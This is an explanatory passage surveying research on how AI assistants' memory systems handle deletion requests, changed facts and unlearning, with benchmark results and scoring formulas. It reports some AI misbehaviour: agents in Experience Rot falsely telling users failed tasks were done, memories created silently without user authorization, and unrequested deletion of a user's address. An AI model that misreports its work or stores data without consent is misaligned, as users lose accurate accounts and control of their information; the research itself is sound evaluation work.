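LangMem scored low on keeping unrelated facts with GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of this was over-deletion, since it deleted at least one user's street address without being asked. But it remembered only about half of the targeted facts even when nobody asked it to forget anything. If it stored unrelated facts equally badly, poor storage explains much of the low score.

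When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read the full history, it couldn't delete anything, yet it also failed more than half of the questions about unrelated facts. In 66 of the 81 failures, it replied that it didn't have the information, although the information was in its prompt. It seems to have applied the request to forget far too broadly.

A correct answer after a replacement request doesn't show that the old information is gone. Most systems learned the new restaurant preference and gave it when asked. But the old preference was still in storage, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it. This hardly matters for a restaurant preference, but it would if the user had replaced an address to get away from somebody.

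Deletion is hardest to define for inferred facts. In the example about the home, the user mentions where they live and when they moved in, and the assistant infers how long they have lived there, so there may be no record of the inferred fact to delete. Under BEMULA, a system can comply either by keeping both source facts and no longer drawing the conclusion, or by deleting the source facts. A system that deleted the user's address to forget how long they had lived there would pass, because the benchmark excludes such source facts from its over-deletion test.

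There are only 13 of these requests, so the margins of error are wide, and Xie and colleagues treat differences between the six types as descriptive. No system resisted more than about 53% of extraction attempts for any type, including inferred facts.

BEMULA tests only deletion requests made in conversation. The researchers never called a system's own delete function, which is closer to what happens when a user presses a delete button. The low scores therefore show that these systems rarely turn a request into a deletion, but not what a deletion would do.

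### AfterDeleteBench: deleting the record but not the summary

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested this by deleting the record themselves. Each test has four steps:

1. A simulated user tells the assistant a secret, such as a private code.
2. The system combines its records into a summary.
3. The researchers delete the original record and check that it is gone, but leave the summary in place.
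4. They ask the assistant for the secret.

A matched assistant goes through the same steps but is given something neutral in place of the secret. If only the exposed assistant can state the secret, it must have learned it from the exposure rather than guessed it.

After a single direct question, Qwen2.5 7B gave the exact secret for 136 of 200 invented users in one test set and 128 of 200 in a second set with unfamiliar wording and kinds of secret. The matched assistants never did. When the store held only individual records, Qwen recovered nothing after the record was deleted.

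The high recovery rate is largely a result of the experiment's design. The summary is the original records joined together, so it contains the secret word for word, and the model receives the entire memory in its prompt. A real summary might leave the secret out, and a real memory search might not return it. The experiment shows how a deletion can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in products.

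The results of a second experiment were less predictable. Each secret was a code with three parts (a region, a word and a number), and the model had the rule for joining them. In one condition, the memory held the parts separately, with no complete copy anywhere. The table shows how often three small models gave the full code in the first test set, which had 104 codes.

| Model | Complete copy left | Only the separate parts left | One part missing | Everything derived from the record removed |
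|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 81.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 96.2% | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |

So failing to find the deleted text in the store is weak evidence that the secret is gone. In the column with one part missing, no model gave the full code, but Mistral still revealed both remaining parts in all 104 cases. Even partial information about an address or a diagnosis could be harmful.

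### Deletion by recorded origin

The last column shows the effect of deletion by recorded origin. Each summary lists the records that went into it. When the user deletes a record, the system removes every summary that lists it, then rebuilds each one from its remaining records, if there are any. After this, recovery was zero in every setting the researchers tested.

They describe the result as an upper limit, because their test program recorded the origin of every summary. A system with gaps in these records would miss some copies. The method also needs the surviving source records to rebuild from, so a system that discards the original conversation after summarizing it would have to delete the whole summary or leave the secret in.

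A deleted secret can also return to memory if the assistant reveals it in an answer and then saves that answer. Saleh and colleagues examined 76 cases in which Qwen had revealed the secret. Qwen revealed it again in a new session in 64 cases when prevented from saving the answer, and in all 76 when allowed to save it. Saving the answer had a weaker and less consistent effect for Mistral, and no effect for Phi-3.

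The researchers also built a filter that blocks such saves. It recognizes the secret's exact text from a cryptographic fingerprint, so it doesn't need to store the secret. But it would miss a paraphrase, and it doesn't remove copies already in the store.

Even the answer format affected the results. In one test, the models were instructed to put the secret in a different field from the one the scoring program read. Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero, although the secret appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 answers and 78 of Phi-3's. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

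### MemCut: evidence that never states the secret

Deletion by recorded origin can't remove information that didn't come from the deleted record. In the diabetes example, the appointment and the question about needles would stay in the store because the user mentioned them separately. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such separately mentioned evidence, with 456 hand-designed secrets hidden in 15 long conversations about work, family and social life.

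In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages show that the company hired the firm, that a certain woman owns it, that she is married to a certain man, and that he is the finance chief. Each of these four facts appears in two messages, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of messages reveal the secret. Deleting both messages about any one fact would be enough to hide the secret, but it would still be recoverable if only one message about each fact were deleted.

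Suppose X is the set of messages that the system deletes, D is the set of messages that state the secret, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the smallest combinations of other messages that imply it. The deletion succeeds if:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

The system has to delete every direct statement and at least one message from each combination. The average secret has about eight pieces of evidence and 16 combinations, but deleting three well-chosen messages is usually enough, and deleting five always is.

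The researchers measured recovery in two ways. The assistant answers a multiple-choice question about the secret using its own search, or the same model receives all the surviving evidence directly. They also compared several ways of deleting. The simplest removes the messages that state the secret and everything derived from them, which amounts to deletion by recorded origin. Guided deletion does the same, then searches for 20 more messages and has a language model choose ten of them to delete. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recovered the secret.

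| Memory system | Own search, after simple deletion | Given the evidence, after simple deletion | Own search, after guided deletion | Given the evidence, after guided deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by message | 59.9% | 98.2% | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| Search by session | 24.3% | 98.7% | 9.9% | 56.8% |
| MemoryBank | 40.1% | 93.0% | 15.8% | 71.7% |
| Nemori | 59.4% | 85.1% | 30.0% | 52.4% |
| LightMem | 66.0% | 88.8% | 23.0% | 41.9% |

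Across four models, between 39% and 76% of the secrets remained recoverable from the evidence after guided deletion. Removing everything derived from the original statement left at least 85% recoverable. The same removal stopped all recovery in AfterDeleteBench because the secrets there had no independent evidence.

Guided deletion looks more successful than it is when judged only by the assistant's answers. With search by message, DeepSeek answered about 10% of the questions, although the store still held enough evidence to answer about 44%. Evidence that the search misses during deletion stays in the store, and the search usually misses it again when the assistant answers. A differently worded question or a better search program could still retrieve it.

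Which figure matters more depends on the threat. A colleague who asks the assistant one question faces roughly the lower risk of finding out, while someone with a copy of the whole store is closer to the higher one. The higher figure is still a worst case, because the model received exactly the relevant messages and four possible answers. (It could decline to answer, and without the evidence it never got one right, so guessing doesn't explain the results.)

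### Why guided deletion misses the evidence

Zhang and colleagues found that the main problem was that the list of 20 candidates contained only about half of the evidence for a typical secret. Deleting all 20 candidates instead of ten lowered recovery by at most 6.5 points. Searching for 60 candidates but deleting only ten lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

In the case of the finance chief's wife, the first 20 candidates included two pieces of evidence, and the model deleted both. But they belonged to different links, so the secret could still be inferred. With 30 candidates, the model had both messages about hiring the firm but deleted only one, so that link remained. With 50, it deleted both messages about the marriage, which broke the chain.

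Secrets of this kind, where each message introduces another person or firm, were the hardest to delete. The messages share names with the deletion request but little of its wording, so similarity search tends to miss them. Secrets that depend on adding up values, such as a debt spread over several payments, were much easier to delete because the messages resemble each other and removing any one value makes the total wrong.

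Guided deletion also removes a lot that is unrelated to the secret. With search by message, the 20 candidates contained about 4.5 pieces of evidence on average, so at least five of the ten deleted messages must have been unrelated. For MemoryBank, the number was at least seven.

Even if the assistant found every related record, making the diagnosis impossible to infer might mean deleting the appointment with the specialist, which the user probably wants to keep. An assistant could ask which records to give up, but none of these benchmarks tests that. We also can't use MemCut to estimate how often users would face this choice, because its researchers gave every secret a trail of evidence, and many real secrets may have none.

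### Unlearning a fact in a model's weights

Unlearning, the removal of facts from a model's weights, has the same problem. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts both can deduce the unlearned one.

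They call a fact k deeply unlearned if it no longer follows from what the model retains:

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

K is the set of facts the model knew, U is the set it has unlearned, R is a set of logical rules, and Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. (In their family example, the rules treat a husband's child as the wife's child too, which real families don't always follow.)

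To test this, the researchers taught four language models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people. They tried to remove one relationship at a time, using four unlearning methods. They measured recall, the share of the facts needed for deep unlearning that the model lost, and accuracy, the share of the remaining facts that it kept.

No method reached 80% on both recall and the share of other facts kept. The best result came from using gradient ascent (ordinary training run in reverse) on Llama 2 7B. At a recall of at least 80%, the model kept 77% of the other facts, so it lost roughly 160 of the 700 facts it had learned when one relationship was removed. A recall of 80% may not be enough, since one surviving combination of facts can still imply the target. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, so it would have looked successful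 if only the target had been tested.

These models were small, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. A September 2026 study by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, uses models with 27 and 31 billion parameters and facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that they have the same parents. The researchers' method, DUMIC, works in three stages:

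1. It searches for chains of facts that connect Ron to Ginny, by questioning the model and by looking in its hidden states for related names that its answers leave out.
2. It has a language model check whether each chain really implies the target, and drops chains that include a fact the model doesn't reliably know.
3. It chooses a set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, and unlearns them along with the target.

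In the last stage, DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and picks the set with the lowest total weight, which tends to spare the facts the model knows best. Wang and colleagues report that the method makes the target much harder to recover than unlearning the target alone, and does less damage than unlearning every supporting fact. However, any chain that the first-stage search misses stays intact, as with MemCut's missing candidates.

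Other researchers take the same view of how to test unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that a model's denial under direct questioning is often not enough evidence that it has forgotten a fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark that combines several forms of multi-step reasoning with attempts to recover the removed facts.

### What do assistant makers say about deletion?

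In June 2026, Ding and colleagues compared the public documentation of several assistants. ChatGPT users can view, change and delete saved memories, turn memory off, delete chats, or use temporary chats, but they must delete each kind of record separately. Microsoft's Copilot lets users ask what it remembers and remove those memories. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps its memory in files that users can open and edit, which should at least make leftover copies there easier to find.

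According to Ding and colleagues, public controls like these usually only let users edit memories or turn memory off, and rarely show which memories the system derived from others. ChatGPT's documentation gives only a limited account of whether deleting a memory affects information derived from it. A user who deletes a saved memory may therefore be unable to tell whether a summary still reflects it. Ding and colleagues compared documentation and did not test the products, which may do more internally than their makers describe.

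In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey based on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that systems can repair what was derived from a bad record. They also point out that it is much easier to prove that a deletion failed than that it worked. A single answer that reveals the deleted information proves failure, but to prove success, a tester has to consider every place where the information could later resurface.

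Users may not know what there is to delete. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real assistant memories, which found that the system had created 96% of them silently, without the user's authorization.

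## What does a stale memory do to an assistant's actions?

Many assistants place orders, change calendars and send messages through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. To order groceries, for example, an assistant might send a shop's ordering tool a list of items, a delivery time and an address. If it enters the user's old Seattle address, the groceries go to Seattle, even if the assistant correctly answers "Portland" when asked where the user lives.

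"Order my usual groceries" is a harder request than the question about where the user lives because it doesn't mention an address. The assistant has to recognize that the tool needs one, search for it, choose between the old and new records, and put the current address in the correct field. It could also copy last month's order, including the old address. Its message to the user is separate from the tool call, so it might say the groceries are going to Portland after sending the order to Seattle. A tester therefore has to check the order the shop received.

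Written advice has a similar problem, as Chao and colleagues found with their practical requests. One reason, according to *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), is that a response can depend on an old fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend activities may assume that the user lives in Seattle without saying so. Sun and He had language models check drafted responses for outdated assumptions. The models found 44% to 100% of those that the question or draft made explicit, but only 6% to 38% of those behind open-ended requests.

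### Do remembered facts reach the tool call?

In *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 400 tasks, which they generated backward from complete tool calls whose values came from earlier conversations. For each call, a model wrote a request that left those values out, such as "book that flight". The researchers kept a request only if another model failed to reconstruct the call without the earlier conversations. Experts checked 200 of the tasks and judged that 91.3% of them needed those conversations.

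The researchers tested seven memory systems with three sizes of Qwen2.5, using 429 conversations. In the main test they supplied the correct tool, so the model only had to fill in the tool's argument values. They graded these values with an F1 score out of 100, which falls when the model leaves out correct values or adds wrong ones. With the largest model, A-Mem scored 35.9, a simple search 35.3 and Mem0 29.0.

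A separate comparison shows how much of the loss came from retrieval:

| Records given to the model | F1 for arguments |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Best search results | 30.7 |
| Exactly the right records | 53.8 |

Better retrieval would help a lot, but the model made many mistakes even when it had exactly what it needed. In another test, only 14% to 18% of calls used the right tool with every argument correct. A common error was inventing a plausible value for a field the user had never specified, when the tool's default was correct.

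These scores don't separate outdated values from other wrong ones. The researchers also removed contradictory statements from the reference history, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what happens when old and new values conflict.

### MERIT: acting on a fact that has changed

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested that directly with a benchmark called MERIT, which covers three kinds of work:

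| Domain | What the tools can do | Facts to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Look up orders, issue refunds, change addresses | An agreed partial refund, a new address |
| IT operations | Search logs, change settings, deploy software | A diagnosed fix, a safe version to return to |
| Personal assistance | Read calendars, create events, send email | Preferred rooms and times, dinner plans |

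Each test is a series of four to six linked sessions. In one session, the user states a fact and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In the hardest tests, the user changes the fact in a later session. Finally, the user makes a request that depends on the fact without repeating it. For example, a customer might agree on a refund, renegotiate the amount, and then ask for the money. A program checks whether the agent refunded the latest amount.

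Two safeguards keep agents from succeeding without memory. An automatic check confirms that the final request and the simulated database don't contain the answer. The agent gets credit only if it completes the task in the final session, because in early runs some agents issued the refund as soon as the customer mentioned it.

The pilot had 9,940 sessions, all with GPT-4.1 mini. It compared having no memory with five designs: full transcripts, search by meaning, a running summary, a fact store that overwrites old values, and a hybrid of the fact store and search. The researchers ran it first with crude versions of the last four and then with realistic ones. They then published their hypotheses for a further 13,500 sessions, which added GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and repeated the GPT-4.1 mini tests three times.

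In the pilot, agents without memory failed every task that depended on an earlier session. The table shows how well agents with memory handled changed facts in the larger experiment, across the three models and three domains.

| Memory design | What happens to the old value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Stays, in chronological order | 100% |
| Running summary | Usually drops out when the model rewrites the summary | 80–100% |
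| Fact store | The new value overwrites it | 70–100% |
| Search by meaning | Stays, and may come back alongside the new value | 30–95% |

Search was also the least predictable design. Using search, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 95% of IT tasks but only 30% of personal-assistance tasks. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate in customer support ranged from 45% to 90% across three runs of the same test.

In the pilot, search returned the latest value in 55 of the hardest tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The 30 is probably a little low because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted. When agents had both the old and new values, they sometimes picked the old one, asked the user, or averaged the two.

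An agent can also fail the task for a good reason. In a small additional test, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks with full transcripts. It quoted the renegotiated refund correctly but sometimes declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was the customer's statement. MERIT counts these refusals as failures, though a real company might prefer them.

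### Stale-Memory Harm

To measure the effect of bad records, Mishra and Mishra added them to memory at rates of 0.1 and 0.3. Some were stale, some contradicted the correct record, and some were irrelevant. Stale-Memory Harm is the resulting loss of success:

SMH(ρ) = TSR_clean − TSR_corrupted(ρ)

Here TSR is the task success rate and ρ is the rate of corruption. If an agent completes 90% of tasks with clean memory and 65% with corrupted memory, its Stale-Memory Harm is 0.25.

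That was also the largest harm they measured with the realistic versions, and the only statistically significant one (p = 0.030 after correction for multiple tests). It occurred in the hybrid design with stale records at the higher rate. The fact store lost 20 points, but this loss did not remain significant after the correction. An earlier fact store, which used hand-written patterns to extract facts, had lost at most 5 points. The language model that replaced the patterns accepted bad records that the patterns had rejected.

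Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that were not significant, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless. The success rates differ by multiples of five points, which suggests about 20 relevant tasks per condition, so the hybrid's loss is roughly five tasks. The researchers corrupted memory only in the pilot and only in customer support, so the result comes from one model in one domain.

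Task success is also a crude measure of harm, because an agent can recover from a bad memory or fail for another reason. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) traced how agents used individual memories and found that they still succeeded in 5 of the 16 runs where using a memory was harmful, and failed in 89 of the 383 runs where it was beneficial.

### When is memory worse than none?

Stale-Memory Harm compares corrupted memory with clean memory. It can't show that memory made an agent perform worse than it would with none, because agents without memory already failed all of these tasks. Showing that would require tasks the agent can solve without memory, so that stale memory could make it fail.

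*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tests how stale notes affect an assistant's actions. In one example, an assistant has to book a meeting room. The prompt always includes the correct room, B, from an official calendar, and in some conditions also an old note that names room A. Without the note, four small Qwen3 models were right at least 98% of the time. An ordinary stale note lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points and hardly affected the other three. But when the researchers made the note look current, including by dating it later than the calendar entry, the largest model followed it every time, and its accuracy fell from about 100% to zero.

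A memory system could create such a note by accident, for instance if it includes an old record in a summary and gives the summary today's date. But the experiment is limited because the largest model had only 8 billion parameters and the calendar was text in the prompt, so the model couldn't look anything up.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, found a similar effect in agents that could check whether their information was outdated. The information was about how to use a tool, not about the user. An agent first scheduled an event by listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renamed the field "guests". On the next request, the agent often used "attendees" again, so the service ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants.

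Across six models, success on the final task depended heavily on whether the agent had used the tool before:

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task, tool unchanged | Earlier task, tool changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, agents told the user that the task was done. Telling agents to read back the saved result and correct any mistake raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Outdated experience was better than none when the final task also needed information from the earlier one, such as who was on the user's review panel. Agents without that information succeeded at most 10% of the time.

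Old memories often help assistants that can check the current state. *Recall or Recheck?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated phones whose contents had changed since the agents' memories were formed. On tasks about the changed information, Qwen3.8-Max succeeded 60.4% of the time when it could search the phone, 9.4% when it had only its memory, and 71.7% when it had both. Some combinations of model and memory system did slightly worse than the model without memory. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 34.9% to 30.2% when the researchers added Mem0, but the difference is about five tasks and could be chance.

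### Deciding what to do with a memory

Before acting on a retrieved memory, an assistant has to decide whether the memory applies. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision with MemoryPolicy-Bench, in which the model chooses whether to use the memory, ignore it, update it with newer information, or ask the user.

Their first version had 480 examples, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies could choose the right option about 90% of the time, and "ignore" was never the right answer. They therefore built a controlled set of 160 examples in 40 groups of four. Within each group, the request stays the same and only the user's history changes. In one group, the assistant has to choose a seat for a flight:

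| Correct choice | What the history contains | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The user prefers an aisle seat on flights | 61.7% | 99.2% |
| Update | The user's flight preference changed from a window seat to a bulkhead aisle seat | 98.3% | 100% |
| Ignore | Only preferences for train seats | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Ask | Too little information to decide | 15.0% | 10.8% |

Across all 40 groups, Llama chose correctly 44.0% of the time and GPT-OSS 54.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama never got all four examples in a group right, and GPT-OSS did so in 1.7% of attempts.

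The high scores for "update" are misleading. Llama's results imply that it chose "update" about 70% of the time, although "update" was the correct answer only a quarter of the time. In the "ignore" example, the user's train preference also changes, so a model that chooses "update" may have detected the change but not that it concerns trains.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. If an assistant has to choose a flight seat and knows only the user's train preferences, asking the user seems at least as sensible as choosing without the memory. Two annotators agreed with the expected answer in every example, but the low scores for "ignore" may still overstate the problem. The benchmark also tests only the decision, so it can't show which seat the assistant would have booked.

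### Actions that rest on a dependent fact

In all of these experiments with changed user facts, the assistant's action depends directly on the fact that changed, such as the refund amount or the seat preference. None changes the user's address and then checks whether the assistant still sets aside 35 minutes for the commute.

This matters when choosing a memory design, because one that handles changed refunds well could still leave a dependent fact, such as the commute, out of date. MERIT's fact store did well because it overwrites old values. Mem0 also updates stored facts, but it failed nearly all of *MEME*'s questions about facts that depend on the updated ones.

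Sun and He come closer because they use STALE, which includes dependent facts. Their system lists what has changed about the user and checks each drafted response against every change, whether or not the response mentions it. This raised the overall score from their previous version's 68.6% to 73.6%. But the system revises written responses and makes no tool calls.

MERIT's format could be extended to dependent facts. A user could mention their drive to work and a plan to rent near the office, say in a later session that they have moved, and then ask the assistant to put a departure time in the calendar. A program could then check the event's time. Scoring is harder if the user never mentioned the plan, because the assistant should then ask about the new commute before creating the event. A program that checks only the calendar would find no event and mark the assistant wrong.

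## How should propagation be scored?

Suppose a tester asks an assistant the same 200 questions before and after a change, each about a dependent fact such as the length of the user's commute. The assistant gets 120 right before the change. Afterward, it gets 48 of those 120 right, plus 20 that it had got wrong.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 48 | 72 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 60 |

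The tester could report three different success rates from these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | (48 + 20) / 200 = 34% | How often does the user now get a correct answer? |
| Right both times | 48 / 200 = 24% | How often did the assistant know the old fact and then revise it? |
| Rate among known facts | 48 / 120 = 40% | When the assistant knew the old fact, how often did it revise it? |

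The second figure is the share of facts known beforehand multiplied by the third figure (60% × 40% = 24%). *HEAMS*, which adapts *MEME*'s questions about deletions and dependent facts, uses this second figure as the main score and reports the other two as diagnostics.

The third figure is closest to what "propagation" means, but it can mislead testers who compare systems. Suppose a second assistant knows only 20 of the facts beforehand and revises 12 of them. Its rate among known facts is 60%, which looks better than 40%, but it was right both before and after the update on only 6% of the questions. The 20 facts it knew may also have been the easiest. A fairer comparison would use only the facts that both assistants knew beforehand.

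Some of the 20 answers that were right only afterward may be lucky guesses. Others may be real, because an assistant could miss the 35-minute commute but later store the ten-minute walk. *HEAMS* warns that an answer beforehand, right or wrong, doesn't prove whether the fact was in memory. The 24% is therefore a cautious estimate.

### What should the tester compare against?

Questioning the system before the change as well as after prevents it from getting credit for facts it never learned. This matters most when the correct answer after the change is "uncertain" or "I don't have that information". In *HEAMS*, an agent with no memory at all passed 94 of 100 questions about deleted facts, but it passed none when scoring also required a correct answer before the deletion. *MEME* applies the same rule and calls it trivial-pass filtering.

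Asking beforehand can interfere with the test, though. In *HEAMS*, the memory system stores ordinary questions along with the agent's answers. If the agent says the commute takes 35 minutes, that answer may become another record of the old value that the system has to correct.

Xie and colleagues avoid this with their paired control, the version of each conversation without the request to forget. They ask each question in a fresh session and don't let the system save its answers. Because the questions come at the same point in both versions, the system also gets no credit for losing facts that would have faded anyway. The control doubles the amount of conversation to process, from 36,900 turns to 73,800.

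However, two runs can differ by chance. Suppose a system stores each fact with a probability of 50%, independently in each run. For 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of facts, it would know the fact in the control run but not in the other run, and it would get credit for forgetting those facts even if it ignored every request. LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna remembered about 50% of the facts in the control version and scored 38% for forgetting, so chance could explain part of that score. The effect of chance is probably smaller than this estimate, because a system tends to store the same facts each time. Running the control version twice would measure it.

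Saleh and colleagues compare against an assistant that never received the secret, and subtract its recovery rate:

ΔRec = Rec(exposed, then deleted) − Rec(never exposed)

A result of zero doesn't show that the deletion worked, since the assistant might have been unable to recall the secret even with the record in place. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this would require another group of assistants that received the secret and kept it. A tester could then estimate the deletion's effect by comparing all three groups. If assistants gave the secret 90% of the time when they kept the record, 40% after deletion and 10% without exposure, the deletion removed (90 − 40) / (90 − 10), or about 63%, of the recovery that exposure had caused.

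### Formulas for the two errors

Wang and colleagues give formulas for under-invalidation and over-invalidation. Let W be the set of records that a change should withdraw or mark as doubtful, and let Ŵ be the set that the system actually withdraws or marks. The sign \ means "without", and ∅ is the empty set.

Under-invalidation = share of cases where W \ Ŵ ≠ ∅

Over-invalidation = share of cases where Ŵ \ W ≠ ∅

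Because one missed record is enough to fail a case, their imitation of CUPMem under-invalidated 100% of cases, even though it found the directly outdated record in 93% of them. Counting records instead of cases would distinguish a system that misses one record from a system that misses all of them:

Under-invalidation by record = |W \ Ŵ| / |W|

Over-invalidation by record = |Ŵ \ W| / |V|

Here V is the set of records that should stay as they are, and the bars denote the number of records in a set. Suppose the move to Portland should affect three records (the address, the commute and the gym) and leave seven unchanged. A system that updates only the address misses two of the three, so its under-invalidation is 67% and its over-invalidation is zero. A system that deletes every record has zero under-invalidation and 100% over-invalidation.

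These formulas apply only to systems that mark or remove records. A plain search system does neither, so testers have to judge it by its answers:

Stale reuse = answers that treat an outdated value as current / all answers

Preservation of history = correct answers about the past / all questions about the past

The score depends heavily on the definition of "outdated". Wang and colleagues count stale reuse only for records that the new evidence directly replaces. An answer that repeated the old Seattle address would count, but one that repeated the 35-minute commute would not. Papers also define "preservation" differently. Xie and colleagues use it for facts unrelated to a deletion request, which the system should keep.

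### How can a useless system score well?

The table shows how four hypothetical systems that follow simple rules would score on different types of question, assuming that the last three know every fact before the change.

| System | Now uncertain, asked only after | Now uncertain, right both times | New value | Unaffected facts | Past values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "uncertain" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
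| Wipes its store after every change | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never revises anything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Revises correctly but overwrites old values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Asking questions before the update exposes a system that always answers "uncertain", but not one that erases its memory. GPT-5 got credit in *MEME* in much the same way when it deleted nearly everything it had stored about a user. Only questions about facts the update doesn't affect reveal this error.

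The mix of questions can also hide a failure. *HEAMS* separately tests whether memory systems obey instructions such as "Do not retain the user's health information." It pairs each of 96 facts with each of 12 such policies, and each fact violates only one policy. A system that ignored the policies and stored everything would be right in 1,056 of 1,152 cases, or 92%. *HEAMS* therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for prohibited and permitted facts, which would give this system 50%. Similarly, a system that ignored a change could score well on a test of propagation if most of the questions concerned facts that the change doesn't affect.

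Xie and colleagues combine four measures in a way that punishes one-sided systems:

Score = √(FE × AR) × √(PR × RLA)

FE measures how often the system forgets a fact when asked, AR how well it resists attempts to extract that fact, PR how well it preserves unrelated facts, and RLA how well it learns similar facts afterward. If any of them is zero, the combined score is zero. LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 40.6%, 35.7%, 74.0% and 89.5% on the four measures, for a combined score of 31.0%. But readers can't tell from the combined score which measure was weak, and a system with 80% on all four would score only 64%. *HEAMS* reports its measures separately, which is more useful to someone who cares more about an assistant forgetting an allergy than about it naming an old gym.

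### What counts as a correct answer?

Judges can mark the same answer differently because their instructions differ. *LycheeMemory V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces *LongMemEval*'s official instructions, which allow an answer to include the old value alongside the new one. For dependent facts, the *HEAMS* instructions require an answer to give only the new value and to state it definitely. Xie and colleagues take a middle position and reject an answer only if it presents an outdated or conflicting value as equally valid.

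The table applies these instructions literally to invented answers to "How do I get to work?", asked by a user who used to drive and now walks.

| Answer | *LongMemEval* | Xie and colleagues | *HEAMS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You walk. It takes ten minutes." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "You used to drive for 35 minutes, but now you walk for ten." | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "It's either a 35-minute drive or a ten-minute walk." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
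| "I don't know how you get to work." | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The second answer is arguably the most helpful of the four, because it shows the user that the assistant noticed the move. The third leaves the user to work out which value is current. Only the middle rule scores these two answers differently.

The *HEAMS* rules are also stricter after the change. Before it, an answer passes if it contains the right value, whatever else it says, but after it, an answer fails if it hedges or uses the future tense. An assistant that always hedges could therefore pass every question before the change and fail every question after it, even if it had stored the new values.

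Tolerance for small errors can cause the opposite problem. When *HEAMS* runs LoCoMo, it tells the judge to accept any duration within 50% of the expected one. That does little harm there, because LoCoMo's questions don't test updates. But if a commute changed from 35 to 45 minutes, the same rule would mark the old answer correct.

For deletions, the judge needs to be told what the assistant should no longer reveal. *MEME*'s reference answer states only that the user removed the information, so *HEAMS* gives the judge the deleted value instead. An answer such as "You asked me to forget your peanut allergy" then fails because it repeats the deleted fact.

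### How reliable are the judge and the scoring program?

Testers usually check an LLM judge by having a person mark some of the same answers. Xie and colleagues chose 100 answers, with roughly equal numbers of passes and fails, and hid the judge's verdicts from the annotator. The two agreed on 98. Agreement alone can be misleading, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

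κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each marker had kept its own totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Both the judge and the annotator passed 54 of the 100 answers, so pₑ = 0.54² + 0.46² ≈ 0.50, and κ = (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.96. *MEME* reports almost the same value, 0.965, for its 144 answers.

Kappa matters most when nearly all answers are wrong, as with *MEME*'s questions about dependent facts. If a system got 3% of them right, a judge that marked every answer wrong would agree with a person 97% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

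Even a good judge can distort very low scores. The judge used by Xie and colleagues passed 1 of the 46 answers that the annotator had failed, or about 2%. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of the failing answers from a system whose true accuracy was 3%, the measured accuracy would be about 5%, and roughly two in five of the passes would be mistakes. The 2% comes from a single error, so the judge's true error rate could be several times higher or close to zero. When scores are low, having a person check every pass may be easiest.

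Using related models to answer and to judge is also risky. Wang and colleagues used the same DeepSeek model for both and note that it might favor its own answers. They did not have people check its judgments.

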